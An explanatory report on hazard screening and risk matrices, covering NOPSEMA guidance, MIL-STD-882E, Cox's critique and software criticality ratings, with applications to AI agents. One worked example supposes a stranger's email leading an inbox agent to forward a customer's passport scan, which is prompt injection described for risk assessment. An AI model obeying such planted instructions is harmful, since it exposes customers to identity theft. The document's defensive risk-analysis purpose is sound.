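# Screening frontier AI systems for unanticipated hazards with ordinal risk ratings

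## How hazard screening and ordinal ratings work

Hazard screening is a quick first assessment of what could go wrong with a system. Assessors list the hazards they can think of, rate each one, and use the ratings to decide which to study in detail and which to set aside. Offshore oil operators, hospitals and aerospace engineers have long worked this way, and AI developers now do something similar. The ratings are often words in a ranked order, such as "remote" or "frequent", because for many hazards nobody has counted how often the event happens.

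A hazard is a source of potential harm, or a system state that can lead to harm. For example, a live high-voltage cable is a hazard, and the electric shock is the harm. Risk is usually defined as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of ...", as in the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary (IEC, *risk*, 2013). Safety engineers mostly use this definition. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from older industries, also lists a broader one, "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which would cover a missed sales target.

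Two careful teams using the same definition can still list different hazards and rate them differently. ICH (2023), the international council that writes common guidelines for drug makers and regulators, notes that stakeholders may see different potential harms in the same situation and may disagree about how probable and severe each harm is.

### From scope to record

Assessors usually define the scope first, then identify hazards, rate them, make a screening decision and produce a written record. *Hazard identification* (2025), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, NOPSEMA, covers most of these steps in detail. Under Australian regulations, an operator's safety case, the written argument that a facility is safe enough, must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident.

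Setting the scope means deciding which equipment, activities and operating modes the assessors will examine, and on what assumptions. If they split a facility into sections, they also have to cover the interfaces between them, and NOPSEMA wants a written reason for any area they leave out. Hazard identification normally happens in a workshop with designers, operators and maintenance staff. A team that stops to debate how likely one hazard is may never identify the others. For all but very simple facilities, NOPSEMA advises finishing identification before starting the ratings.

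To rate a hazard, assessors pick a likelihood level and a severity level from prepared scales. They often then look up a combined risk level in a risk matrix, a table with one scale along each side. They screen the hazard using a rule agreed beforehand, for instance that any hazard rated "low" gets no further study.

NOPSEMA is stricter than that. It asks whether a hazard could lead to an event that kills several people, and it tells operators not to drop a hazard simply because they think it very unlikely. Operators often judge a hazard unlikely because they assume the existing controls (alarms, valves, procedures) work well. But controls deteriorate, new ones are often unproven, and staff may neglect a control whose importance they don't recognise. Emergency planners also need to know about unlikely events. Where it is unclear whether a hazard could cause a major accident, NOPSEMA advises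 operators to keep it in.

The record usually takes the form of a risk register. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues that a register should list the risks along with the scope, the assumptions, the methods of identification and a history of changes. Operators are supposed to review it at set intervals, and also after a modification, an accident or a near miss, or when a control turns out to be deficient.

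### Building the list

The UK Ministry of Defence frames hazard identification as a question: "What Hazards and Accidents might affect this system and how could they happen?" Assessors can approach it in several ways.

The screening method that takes the least effort is a checklist, a prepared list of hazards or questions that assessors go through. It lets them draw on other people's experience. NOPSEMA recommends using one only as a final check, because a general list can miss hazards specific to one facility and doesn't encourage lateral thinking. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies use taxonomies of risk, which can serve as checklists. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett also caution that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness.

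Structured what-if questions leave more to the team. In the version that the UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* describes, four to eight people take one category at a time, such as maintenance or operating errors, and pose as many "what if" questions as they can before answering any. They consult a checklist only after brainstorming, so that they don't just copy from it. In the ministry's sample log sheet, which covers the transfer of fuel from one ship to another, the team asks what would happen if the operator connected to the wrong tank. The tank might overfill, and the existing safeguard is operator training, so the team recommends an independent check of the destination tank. If nobody thinks of an important question, the analysis is likely to miss the problem, and a later reviewer has no formal structure to audit against.

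A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is more methodical. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries developed it in the 1960s for chemical plants. The team divides a design into sections and applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to parameters such as flow and pressure. For example, "reverse" applied to "flow" gives backflow. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. By working through the combinations, the team considers deviations that none of its members has seen. However, NOPSEMA notes that a HAZOP may miss hazards that arise from interactions between sections, because the team examines one section at a time.

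In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts break a system into components, or a process into steps, ask how each can fail, and trace how each failure affects the whole. In many versions, they also score each failure. FMEA suits equipment such as firewater pumps and gas detectors, but it has no obvious place to record a hazard that arises while every part works as designed.

NOPSEMA suggests operators may need to combine techniques. It wants them to treat past incidents as a supplement, because the incidents on record are a small sample of those that could happen.

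### What an ordinal rating can bear

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales into four types, all of which appear in a running race. The number on a runner's shirt is nominal because it only identifies the runner. Finishing position is ordinal. The runner in second place beat the runner in third, but the margin could be a second or an hour. The time of day at which a runner finishes is on an interval scale. The gap from 10:40 to 10:50 equals the gap from 11:00 to 11:10, but the zero is a convention, so it makes no sense to call ten o'clock twice five o'clock. Elapsed time since the start is on a ratio scale because it has a true zero, so forty minutes is twice twenty.

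Hazard ratings, like finishing positions in a race, give an order but not the size of the gaps between ranks. The one-to-seven agreement scales used in surveys are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that there is no reason at the outset to think the step from 5 to 6 on such a scale equals the step from 6 to 7.

Stevens classifies scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information they carry. On an ordinal scale, the numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the same order. This preserves comparisons of higher, lower and equal, as well as the median and simple counts, such as how many hazards rank "critical" or worse. It can change differences, sums, averages and products.

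Suppose two hazards are rated from 1 to 4 for likelihood and severity. Hazard A has likelihood 1 and severity 4, and hazard B has 3 on both. B scores higher whether the ratings are added (6 against 5) or multiplied (9 against 4). If the top severity level is renumbered as 10, the order of the levels and the hazards themselves stay the same, but A now scores higher on both the sum (11 against 6) and the product (10 against 9). When one hazard ranks higher on both scales, the order of the levels is enough to show that it is riskier. When each hazard ranks higher on one scale, as with A and B, somebody has to decide how much extra severity outweighs how much extra likelihood. Every scoring formula and risk matrix includes such a decision, even if nobody discussed it.

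Many statisticians find this too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that analysts have often got useful results from the forbidden statistics, and that the statistics should be judged by that experience. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data is often fruitful, but added that the averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

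That is a fair defence of averaging survey answers, but it helps hazard ratings less. The steps between severity levels can be very unequal. For example, OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, describes a four-level European scale that runs from injuries treatable with first aid to death. A team rating a rare catastrophe also lacks experience to draw on. It can't check its ratings against an accident that has never happened, the way an insurer can check whether its scores predicted claims.

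### One hazard, followed through

Suppose a travel agency lets an AI agent read its inbox and send replies without approval. The assessors set the scope as the agent, the mailbox and the customer files. They leave out the payment system because the agent has no access to it, and they record that reason.

The first entry from the workshop, "agent sends a bad email", is too vague to rate. NOPSEMA has the same complaint about operators who write only "corrosion". Someone then asks what would happen if an incoming message contained text that the agent treated as an instruction. After some discussion the entry becomes "a stranger's email tells the agent to forward a customer's passport scan, and the agent does it". The consequence is identity theft, possibly for many customers if the stranger repeats the trick. The existing safeguard is a filter that blocks attachments to addresses the agency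 has never written to.

Everyone agrees that the severity is "serious". The likelihood is harder to rate, since the agent has been running for only two weeks and there are no incidents to count. One assessor says "unlikely" because of the filter, but another says "possible" because nobody has tested it. On the agency's matrix, a "serious" hazard is a low risk if it is "unlikely" and a medium risk if it is "possible", and only the medium risk would get further study. The decision therefore depends on a likelihood rating for which nobody has data. Because a control can be less robust than it looks, the team chooses "possible" and sends the hazard on to detailed study. They record in the register that the likelihood is a judgement and that the filter is untested.

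### Unlisted, screened out, or rated without data

Suppose the agent's emails reach another company's agent, and the two agree on a booking that no human wanted. If nobody in the workshop asked about this possibility, it is an unlisted hazard, with no row in the register and no rating for a reviewer to question.

If the team had rated the passport scan hazard "unlikely", it would have been screened out. It would still have a row with a rating and, ideally, a reason. Someone could reopen the decision if the filter failed or the agent gained a new tool.

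The passport hazard currently has a rating but no frequency data, meaning no record of how often the event has happened in a known amount of use. Its rating of "possible" looks the same as one based on ten years of counts, unless the register shows which ratings are based on such data.

These situations are easy to confuse from outside, because an old study may omit a hazard for different reasons. NOPSEMA warns operators not to treat such an omission as evidence of safety. The earlier search may have been inadequate, the assessors may have screened the hazard out on a false assumption, or the facility may have changed since.

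A common way to sort hazards is a grid of knowns and unknowns, with one axis for whether the hazard is on the list and the other for whether anyone has the relevant knowledge.

| | Somebody has the knowledge | Nobody has it |
|---|---|---|
| **On the list** | Known known: a hazard with frequency data | Known unknown: a hazard with a rating from judgement alone |
| **Not on the list** | Unknown known: an operator or an old incident report could have supplied it | Unknown unknown: nobody has thought of it |

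The bottom row of the grid is useful because its two kinds of hazard are found in different ways. Wider consultation can uncover an unknown known, which is one good reason for NOPSEMA's requirement that the workforce take part in the workshop. Finding an unknown unknown takes new ideas, new tests or an accident. Screened-out hazards can fall in either cell of the top row. They have no cell of their own because the grid sorts hazards by knowledge, and screening out is a decision.

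### Why frontier AI strains the procedure

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Safety standards call for identifying a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, but both lists would be long for a model that can draft letters, write software and answer chemistry questions. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. They add that HAZOP, FMEA and similar techniques were developed for bounded, deterministic systems. "More flow" is a meaningful deviation for a pipe because the pipe has a design flow, but it is much less clear what would count as a deviation in a chatbot's answer to an arbitrary question.

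Capabilities also change between versions, so an assessment can go out of date quickly. This can happen even if the model stays the same, because evaluators may test it with fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Developers also often assess a model early, but many harms appear only after other companies have built it into products.

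The short record of AI incidents also makes likelihood hard to estimate. US aviation guidance holds that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and the UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. An industry can use such limits only if it can estimate these rates. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. Databases of AI incidents exist, but many depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that these may over-represent events that drew public attention. Many of the safeguards are also recent, and some have no sustained record of use. This weakens any likelihood rating that depends on them, such as the travel agency's "unlikely" rating, which depended on its filter.

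## The risk matrix in the US military safety standard

MIL-STD-882, the US military's safety standard for weapons and equipment, has a published risk matrix, so outsiders can check how each square weighs severity against likelihood. The standard has also been influential well beyond the military. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, lists an earlier edition among the standards that encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices.

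The current edition of the standard is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety*, which the Department of Defense published in 2012. In *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega, reported that the department had amended the standard in September 2023 and that a working group had since found 62 gaps in it. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it or adopting one from outside government, so a successor, MIL-STD-882F, was possible but not certain. A US Air Force test centre, the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, still cited the amended 882E in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* in May 2026.

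### Categories, bands and squares

For each hazard, assessors first choose one of four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the harms in that row.

| Severity | Injury or illness | Environmental impact | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
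| 3 Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The top category has no ceiling, so an accident that kills one person and an accident that kills a thousand are both Catastrophic.

They then choose a probability level. The standard defines each level in words, and an appendix adds numerical bands as an example.

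| Probability | Wording for a single item | Example band |
|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 0.1 or more |
| B Probable | Will occur several times in its life | 0.01 to under 0.1 |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime in its life | 0.001 to under 0.01 |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 0.000001 to under 0.001 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that assessors can assume it may not occur | Under 0.000001 |

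The standard also has a level F, Eliminated, for hazards that assessors identified and engineers then removed. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to level F.

The bands are optional, and a programme can use other numbers if it documents them. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative data on how often an event happens, but where there are none it considers relying on the written descriptions of the levels "necessary and appropriate", so a team with no frequency data still has to choose a level. The department has a separate scheme for software that leaves probability out.

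The verbal definitions of the probability levels can also conflict with the numerical ones. An event with a probability of 0.05 over an item's whole life will most likely never happen to that item, yet 0.05 falls in the band for "will occur several times". The two agree only if the probability refers to a unit shorter than the item's life, such as one flight or one missile firing. The department leaves the choice of unit to the programme, but the Arnold Engineering Development Complex requires every analysis to state the period of exposure, because a probability has no meaning without one.

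The severity and probability ratings form a code, such as 1D for a hazard that is Catastrophic and Remote. Assessors look the code up in the matrix to get one of four risk levels.

| | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **B Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **C Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
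| **D Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **E Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level determines who must accept the risk before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering defence systems, the acquisition executive of the military service or agency accepts High risks. An official at the level of program executive officer accepts Serious risks, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

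### Two hazards in the wrong order

Suppose a programme has two hazards, X and Y, and its engineers know the probability that each will cause an accident in a year of service. For X, the probability is 0.0009 and the accident would cost $9 million. For Y, the probability is 0.000002 and the accident would cost $10 million. Neither accident would injure anyone.

A common way to compare X and Y is by expected loss, the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. This is the average yearly loss over a very long period. For X it is 0.0009 × $9 million, or $8,100. For Y it is 0.000002 × $10 million, or $20.

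Both probabilities fall in the Remote band. X is Critical because its loss is below $10 million, so its code is 2D and its level is Medium. Y just reaches the Catastrophic category, so its code is 1D and its level is Serious. The matrix therefore ranks Y above X, although X has about 400 times the expected loss. The programme manager can accept X without anyone else's approval, but a more senior official has to accept Y, and the users' representative has to agree.

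The reversal comes from where the category boundaries lie. X is 450 times as likely as Y, but both fall in the Remote band, which spans a factor of 1,000. Their losses differ by only 11% but fall on opposite sides of a category boundary.

An organisation may reasonably look beyond expected loss, because it may fear one enormous loss more than a series of small losses that add up to the same amount. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex makes a similar point about its own matrix, describing the fact that a step down in severity isn't proportional to a step down in probability as an expression of "hazard aversion". If Y could kill someone, many people would accept the Serious rating whatever the expected loss. But aversion to large losses can hardly explain the ranking of X and Y, because the two losses are almost the same size.

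### Cox's analysis

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed that such problems follow from the mathematics of risk matrices in general. One is range compression, where a matrix gives the same rating to risks of very different sizes. In MIL-STD-882E, a hazard with code 2D can have an expected loss anywhere from $1 (0.000001 × $1 million) to almost $10,000 (0.001 × $10 million). Each of the four risk levels covers an even wider range because it combines several squares.

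| Level | Squares | Possible expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | $10,000 or more |
| Serious | 4 | $10 or more |
| Medium | 8 | Any amount |
| Low | 3 | Under $1,000 |

A Medium rating can cover any amount of expected loss because it includes hazards that are Improbable and Catastrophic. Their probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, and their loss has no upper limit.

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly selected pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The table above shows how the fraction can be so small. Two hazards at the same level can't be ranked by level, and the order of two hazards at different levels is certain only if the levels' ranges of expected loss don't overlap. High and Low are the only two levels whose ranges don't overlap, because every High hazard has an expected loss of at least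 $10,000 and every Low hazard has an expected loss below $1,000.

If hazards are spread evenly over the 20 squares, the chance that a random pair has one High hazard and one Low hazard is 2 × 5/20 × 3/20, or 7.5%. For the other 92.5% of pairs, the levels alone don't guarantee which hazard is larger, though a Serious hazard will often be larger than a Medium one. Assessors can order more pairs by using the codes. For example, any hazard with code 2C has a larger expected loss than any hazard with code 3E, even though the Serious and Medium levels overlap.

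The X and Y example is an instance of Cox's next result, that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. The problem gets much worse when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be less frequent. Here are three made-up hazards with that pattern.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected loss | Code | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
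| Fuel spill | 0.009 | $90,000 | $810 | 4C | Low |
| Hangar fire | 0.00005 | $2 million | $100 | 2D | Medium |
| Loss of a drone | 0.000002 | $10 million | $20 | 1D | Serious |

The matrix ranks all three in reverse order. Tossing a coin for each pair would give the right order half the time on average, while following the matrix gives the wrong order for every pair. This is what Cox means by calling matrices potentially "worse than useless".

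When severity and probability are negatively correlated, the two scales put every pair of hazards in opposite orders, so the ranking depends on how the matrix weighs one against the other. Here probability falls faster than severity rises, so the mild hazards have the larger expected losses, and a matrix that gives more weight to severity will rank the hazards backwards. If severity rose faster than probability fell, the same matrix could get the order right, so negative correlation makes this failure possible but doesn't guarantee it. Such a correlation is not unusual, since small spills and minor injuries are usually more common than explosions.

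Cox also concludes that the categories can't be used to allocate money effectively between safety measures. Suppose engineers can cut the probability of hazard X from 0.0009 to 0.000002. The expected loss falls from $8,100 to $18, but X stays at Medium. Or they can cut the cost of hazard Y from $10 million to $9.9 million, which saves an average of 20 cents a year but moves Y from Serious to Medium. A manager trying to reduce the number of Serious risks would choose the second measure.

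The choice of category is often unclear too. An engine fire may usually cost $200,000 but in rare cases kill the crew. A team that rates the usual outcome might call the hazard Marginal and Occasional, which is Medium, while one that rates the worst outcome might call it Catastrophic and Remote, which is Serious. Cox warns that different users may give opposite ratings to the same quantitative risk. Written rules can help, but they can also conflict. The Arnold complex tells assessors to use the "worst-credible" outcome, but another entry in its glossary defines severity by the "most credible" mishap.

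Dividing the list more finely can also change the ratings. A Catastrophic accident with a probability of 0.0015 is Occasional and rates High. If the team finds that two separate causes contribute equally and gives each its own row, each row has a probability of 0.00075, which is Remote. Both rows then rate Serious, and the acquisition executive no longer has to sign, even though the danger is the same. The Arnold complex has good reasons to ask for separate rows, since different causes often need different controls, but somebody then has to look at the total.

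### The case for keeping it

Most of these criticisms depend on numbers that assessors rarely have. Readers can tell that the matrix misranks X and Y only because the example gives their probabilities. A team that has just started to design a missile may know little more than that one failure seems less likely than another. With a matrix, it can work through dozens of hazards quickly and move on to the controls. This is a fairly strong argument for using matrices early in a design, but a weaker one for relying on their rankings, because the same errors can occur when nobody has the data to notice them.

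Matrices can also improve the discussion. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) point out in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* that risk managers often use a matrix as a prompt to think through what could happen and what they could do about it. If one engineer rates a hazard's probability as Remote and another as Occasional, they have a specific disagreement to resolve. The military matrix also helps decide who signs off on each risk. Sorting risks roughly into four levels may be good enough for that, especially if officials treat the required signature as a minimum and escalate anything that worries them.

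Cox recommends using risk matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements embedded in them, but he does not call for abolishing them. He also notes that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. The evidence that they help is therefore thin, and much of the case against them consists of mathematical results that show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

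A better matrix design can limit the size of ranking errors. Suppose the bands on both scales are logarithmic, with each band ten times as wide as the one below it, and a hazard's score is the sum of its two level numbers. One step up in probability then has the same effect on the expected loss as one step up in severity. Each square covers a hundredfold range of expected losses, and all squares with the same score cover the same range. These ranges overlap by a factor of ten when the scores differ by one, and don't overlap when the scores differ by two or more. A hazard with a lower score can still have a larger expected loss than one with a higher score, but always by less than a factor of ten. If the bands are fivefold, the difference is always less than a factor of five.

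The bands in MIL-STD-882E come close to this design except at the ends of the scales and in the Remote row. Splitting that row into three tenfold bands would put X two rows above Y and give X the higher score. The split would only help if assessors could distinguish a probability of one in 5,000 from one in 500,000, and a team without frequency data may not be able to.

### How people read a matrix

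Even a well-designed matrix fails if readers misunderstand the steps between its levels. On a likelihood scale of 1 to 5, they may assume that a level 4 hazard is twice as likely as a level 2 hazard. The UK's National Risk Register, a government assessment of the threats facing the country, uses likelihood bands that run from below 0.2% to above 25%. Each band is five times as high as the one before, so a level 4 hazard is about 25 times as likely as a level 2 hazard.

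Sutherland and colleagues used the register as the model for two randomised online experiments with members of the UK public. In the first, 1,426 people saw two hypothetical flood risks, A and B, in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high end, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks had its likelihood reduced more.

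Participants averaged 7.60 out of 18 with the standard matrix and 7.21 with plain text, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than text, and its average was just 7.75. Participants could read the standard matrix well enough to average 6.80 on eight simpler questions, such as which risk had the greater impact, but they had trouble judging how much the risks differed.

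The second experiment tested the labels. The researchers divided 1,273 new participants among 12 versions, which varied the format (standard matrix, growing cells or text), the labels and the position of the key. Half the versions labelled the levels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the other half 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. All participants learned that each level was five times the one before. Those who saw the labels 1 to 625 averaged 10.39 out of 18, compared with 7.61 for those who saw 1 to 5.

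Some of the gain could have come from questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, since people could almost read those answers off the new labels. The researchers repeated the analysis without these questions, and a large effect remained. Moving the key onto the axes made no overall difference. People with the new labels did slightly worse on the simplest questions, perhaps because the numbers were unfamiliar.

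These participants were members of the public, so trained safety engineers might do better. Sutherland and colleagues cite some evidence that expertise doesn't remove the problem. In an earlier survey of professional ecologists, 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes, compared with 93% for ordinary scales. The experiments also tested only how people read a finished matrix. Better labels wouldn't help if assessors had already put a hazard in the wrong square.

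MIL-STD-882E labels its severity categories 1 to 4 and its probability levels A to E. Neither set of labels shows the size of the steps. For example, probabilities within the Remote band can differ by a factor of a thousand, but those within the Occasional band only by a factor of ten. Printing the numerical bands along the edges of the matrix would take little effort, and the second experiment suggests that making the steps visible could help. The experiment doesn't show how much it would help military assessors, and printing numbers next to a rating would be misleading if assessors chose that rating from the wording alone.

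### A hazard with no row

Programmes that follow MIL-STD-882E keep a hazard log, which the standard calls a hazard tracking system. It lists each identified hazard with its ratings, its controls and who accepted the risk. A hazard that nobody identified has no severity category or probability level, so assessors can't place it in the matrix. It has no risk level, not even Low, which somebody has to assign, or Eliminated, which is only for hazards that assessors identified first. The signed risk acceptances don't cover it either, because the Department of Defense requires officials to accept the risks of "known system-related hazards".

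A hazard's absence from the log is therefore better evidence that the system doesn't have it when the search was more thorough. The department requires a systematic search that covers hardware, software, human interfaces and the system's whole life, and that draws on accident data and lessons from similar systems. The standard also describes more specialised searches, including one for hazards that arise when several systems work together, but these are optional and apply only if a contract names them. Two programmes can both follow the standard and still search to different depths.

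The department expects to find new hazards after a system enters service, whether through accident reports, user feedback or experience with similar systems. The programme must then rate each new hazard and have the right official accept the risk, though a hazard revealed by an accident may already have hurt people by the time it is rated.

The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's glossary defines "unidentified risk" as risk that nobody has identified but that a mishap may reveal. It defines residual risk, which remains after all the controls, as the sum of the acceptable risk and the unidentified risk. This definition allows for hazards missing from the log, but it gives no value for the unidentified risk, so the sum can't be calculated. A commander who accepts the residual risk therefore accepts a risk of unknown size, even if every row in the log is rated Low.

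The unknown part of the risk may not be small, because a new system can have a common failure that its designers never considered. The Department of Energy's *Unidentified Risks*, a glossary entry for its own projects, suggests that people may miss a risk because its probability is so small that its occurrence is "virtually unimaginable". This gives some support to the idea that people would have thought of anything likely, but the entry also allows for risks of a kind that nobody anticipated, and these needn't be rare.

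The Arnold complex has clearer rules for hazards that are in the log but lack data. Analysts may not omit a hazard because they can't quantify it. When the main protection is a person doing something correctly, they may not rate the probability below Occasional, since human error rates in safety-critical work run from 0.001 to 0.1. Even a confident team can't go below this minimum, and applying it requires no accident record for the particular system. But analysts can apply it only to hazards already in the log.

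## Rating software that has no failure rate

The ordinary matrix in MIL-STD-882E requires a probability for every hazard, but the Department of Defense does not rely on one for software. It says that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine, and that historical data can't supply it because most software is specific to one application. Assessors instead rate how much control the software has. Standards for aircraft and medical devices also avoid the probability, in slightly different ways.

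### Faults that don't wear in or out

If a manufacturer runs 1,000 identical pumps until they break, some bearings will wear out early and some late. The failure times give a rate that should apply fairly well to the next pump from the same factory. Software doesn't wear out. Suppose a booking program divides the fare by the number of passengers, and its programmers forgot that someone might enter zero. Every copy has this fault from the day of release and crashes whenever someone enters zero, but running 1,000 copies on ordinary bookings would never reveal it.

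Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that a program is in one sense either correct or incorrect. But its inputs arrive unpredictably, so it fails unpredictably, and in use it has a failure rate. That rate depends on the program's environment as much as on the program itself. One travel agency might never see a crash that another, with a badly designed web form, sees every day. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. Assessors therefore can't look up a program's failure rate as they can a bearing's.

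Chatbots complicate this a little because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may cause a failure on one run and not on the next. But every copy is still equally likely to fail on that prompt.

### What a clean test can show

Engineers can instead test the program itself and count failures. Let *p* be the probability that it fails on any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which they often don't. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers usually take the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

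(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.3%. The true failure probability may be far lower, or even zero, but if it were above 0.3%, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. After *t* hours without failure, the upper bound on the hourly failure rate is about 3/*t*, so showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion failure-free hours. That is roughly 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand. The target is strict, but Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30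 years.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion by asking how long testers would wait for the first failure. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is about ten billion hours, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They allow an exception for software that receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait shrinks to 1.3 years. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up this way.

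Littlewood and Strigini also calculate the chance that software that has run for *t* hours without failure will run for another *s*. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, it is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A billion hours without failure therefore gives only an even chance of another billion. To expect much more than that, the observer needs a strong belief in the software's reliability from a source other than the test.

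Removing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the testing enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers fixed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Running several separately written programs and taking a vote helps most when the programs rarely fail together. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder, so different programmers get them wrong. A developer who uses one AI model to check another should probably expect some shared failures too.

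### Rating authority instead of likelihood

The Department of Defense's scheme combines the ordinary severity category with a software control category to give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, shown in the last four columns below.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of a planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
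| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant protections against each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | Informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

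Categories 2 and 3 also cover some software that only displays information, if operators need it urgently or make critical decisions with it.

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning the minimum checking that engineers must do. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. At index 4 they need only do safety testing, and at index 5 they don't have to do any checking.

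If a programme leaves out work that index 1 requires, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. Missing work at index 2 counts as Serious, though the Arnold Engineering Development Complex treats Serious software risks as High. Raising the risk rating when work is missing is sensible, because with the ordinary matrix a team without data can still write "Improbable".

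Engineers must then rate any defects the checks find. The standard's optional guidance is to count the independent barriers that remain between the defect and a Catastrophic or Critical accident. The defect is rated High if no barriers remain, Serious if one remains, and Medium if two remain. Counting barriers is easier than estimating a probability, but the count is misleading if one event can disable several barriers at once.

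### An agent that acts without approval

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent set the chlorine dose at a treatment works without anyone approving its commands. A large overdose could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. If nothing can detect an overdose and stop it before the water reaches homes, the agent belongs in category 1. If a separate sensor that the agent can't disable shuts off the pump in time, the agent belongs in category 2.

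Both categories give an index of 1, so the sensor makes the water safer but doesn't reduce the checking required. If the worst outcome were only Critical, the sensor would lower the index from 1 to 2 and the company could skip the code analysis. Requiring an operator to confirm each dose might move the agent to category 3, but only if the works also had redundant protections against each hazardous condition.

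*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents another scale, which comes from a US Army safety office. Its top two levels separate AI decisions that people can override from those they can't. The control categories depend instead on whether an intervention would come in time. If a manager could switch the agent off but would take an hour to notice the overdose, people can override the agent, but it may still belong in category 1.

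The required checks also fit the agent poorly. Mutuel considers current safety requirements "likely not adapted" to AI, and lists the control categories and the level of rigor among the parts that need adapting. Engineers can read the code that connects the agent to the pump, but the agent's choices depend mainly on numerical weights set during training, which nobody can review line by line. The company would therefore have to rely heavily on testing. If it simulated 10,000 independent days of operation without an overdose, the upper bound would be 0.03% per day, or about one overdose every nine years.

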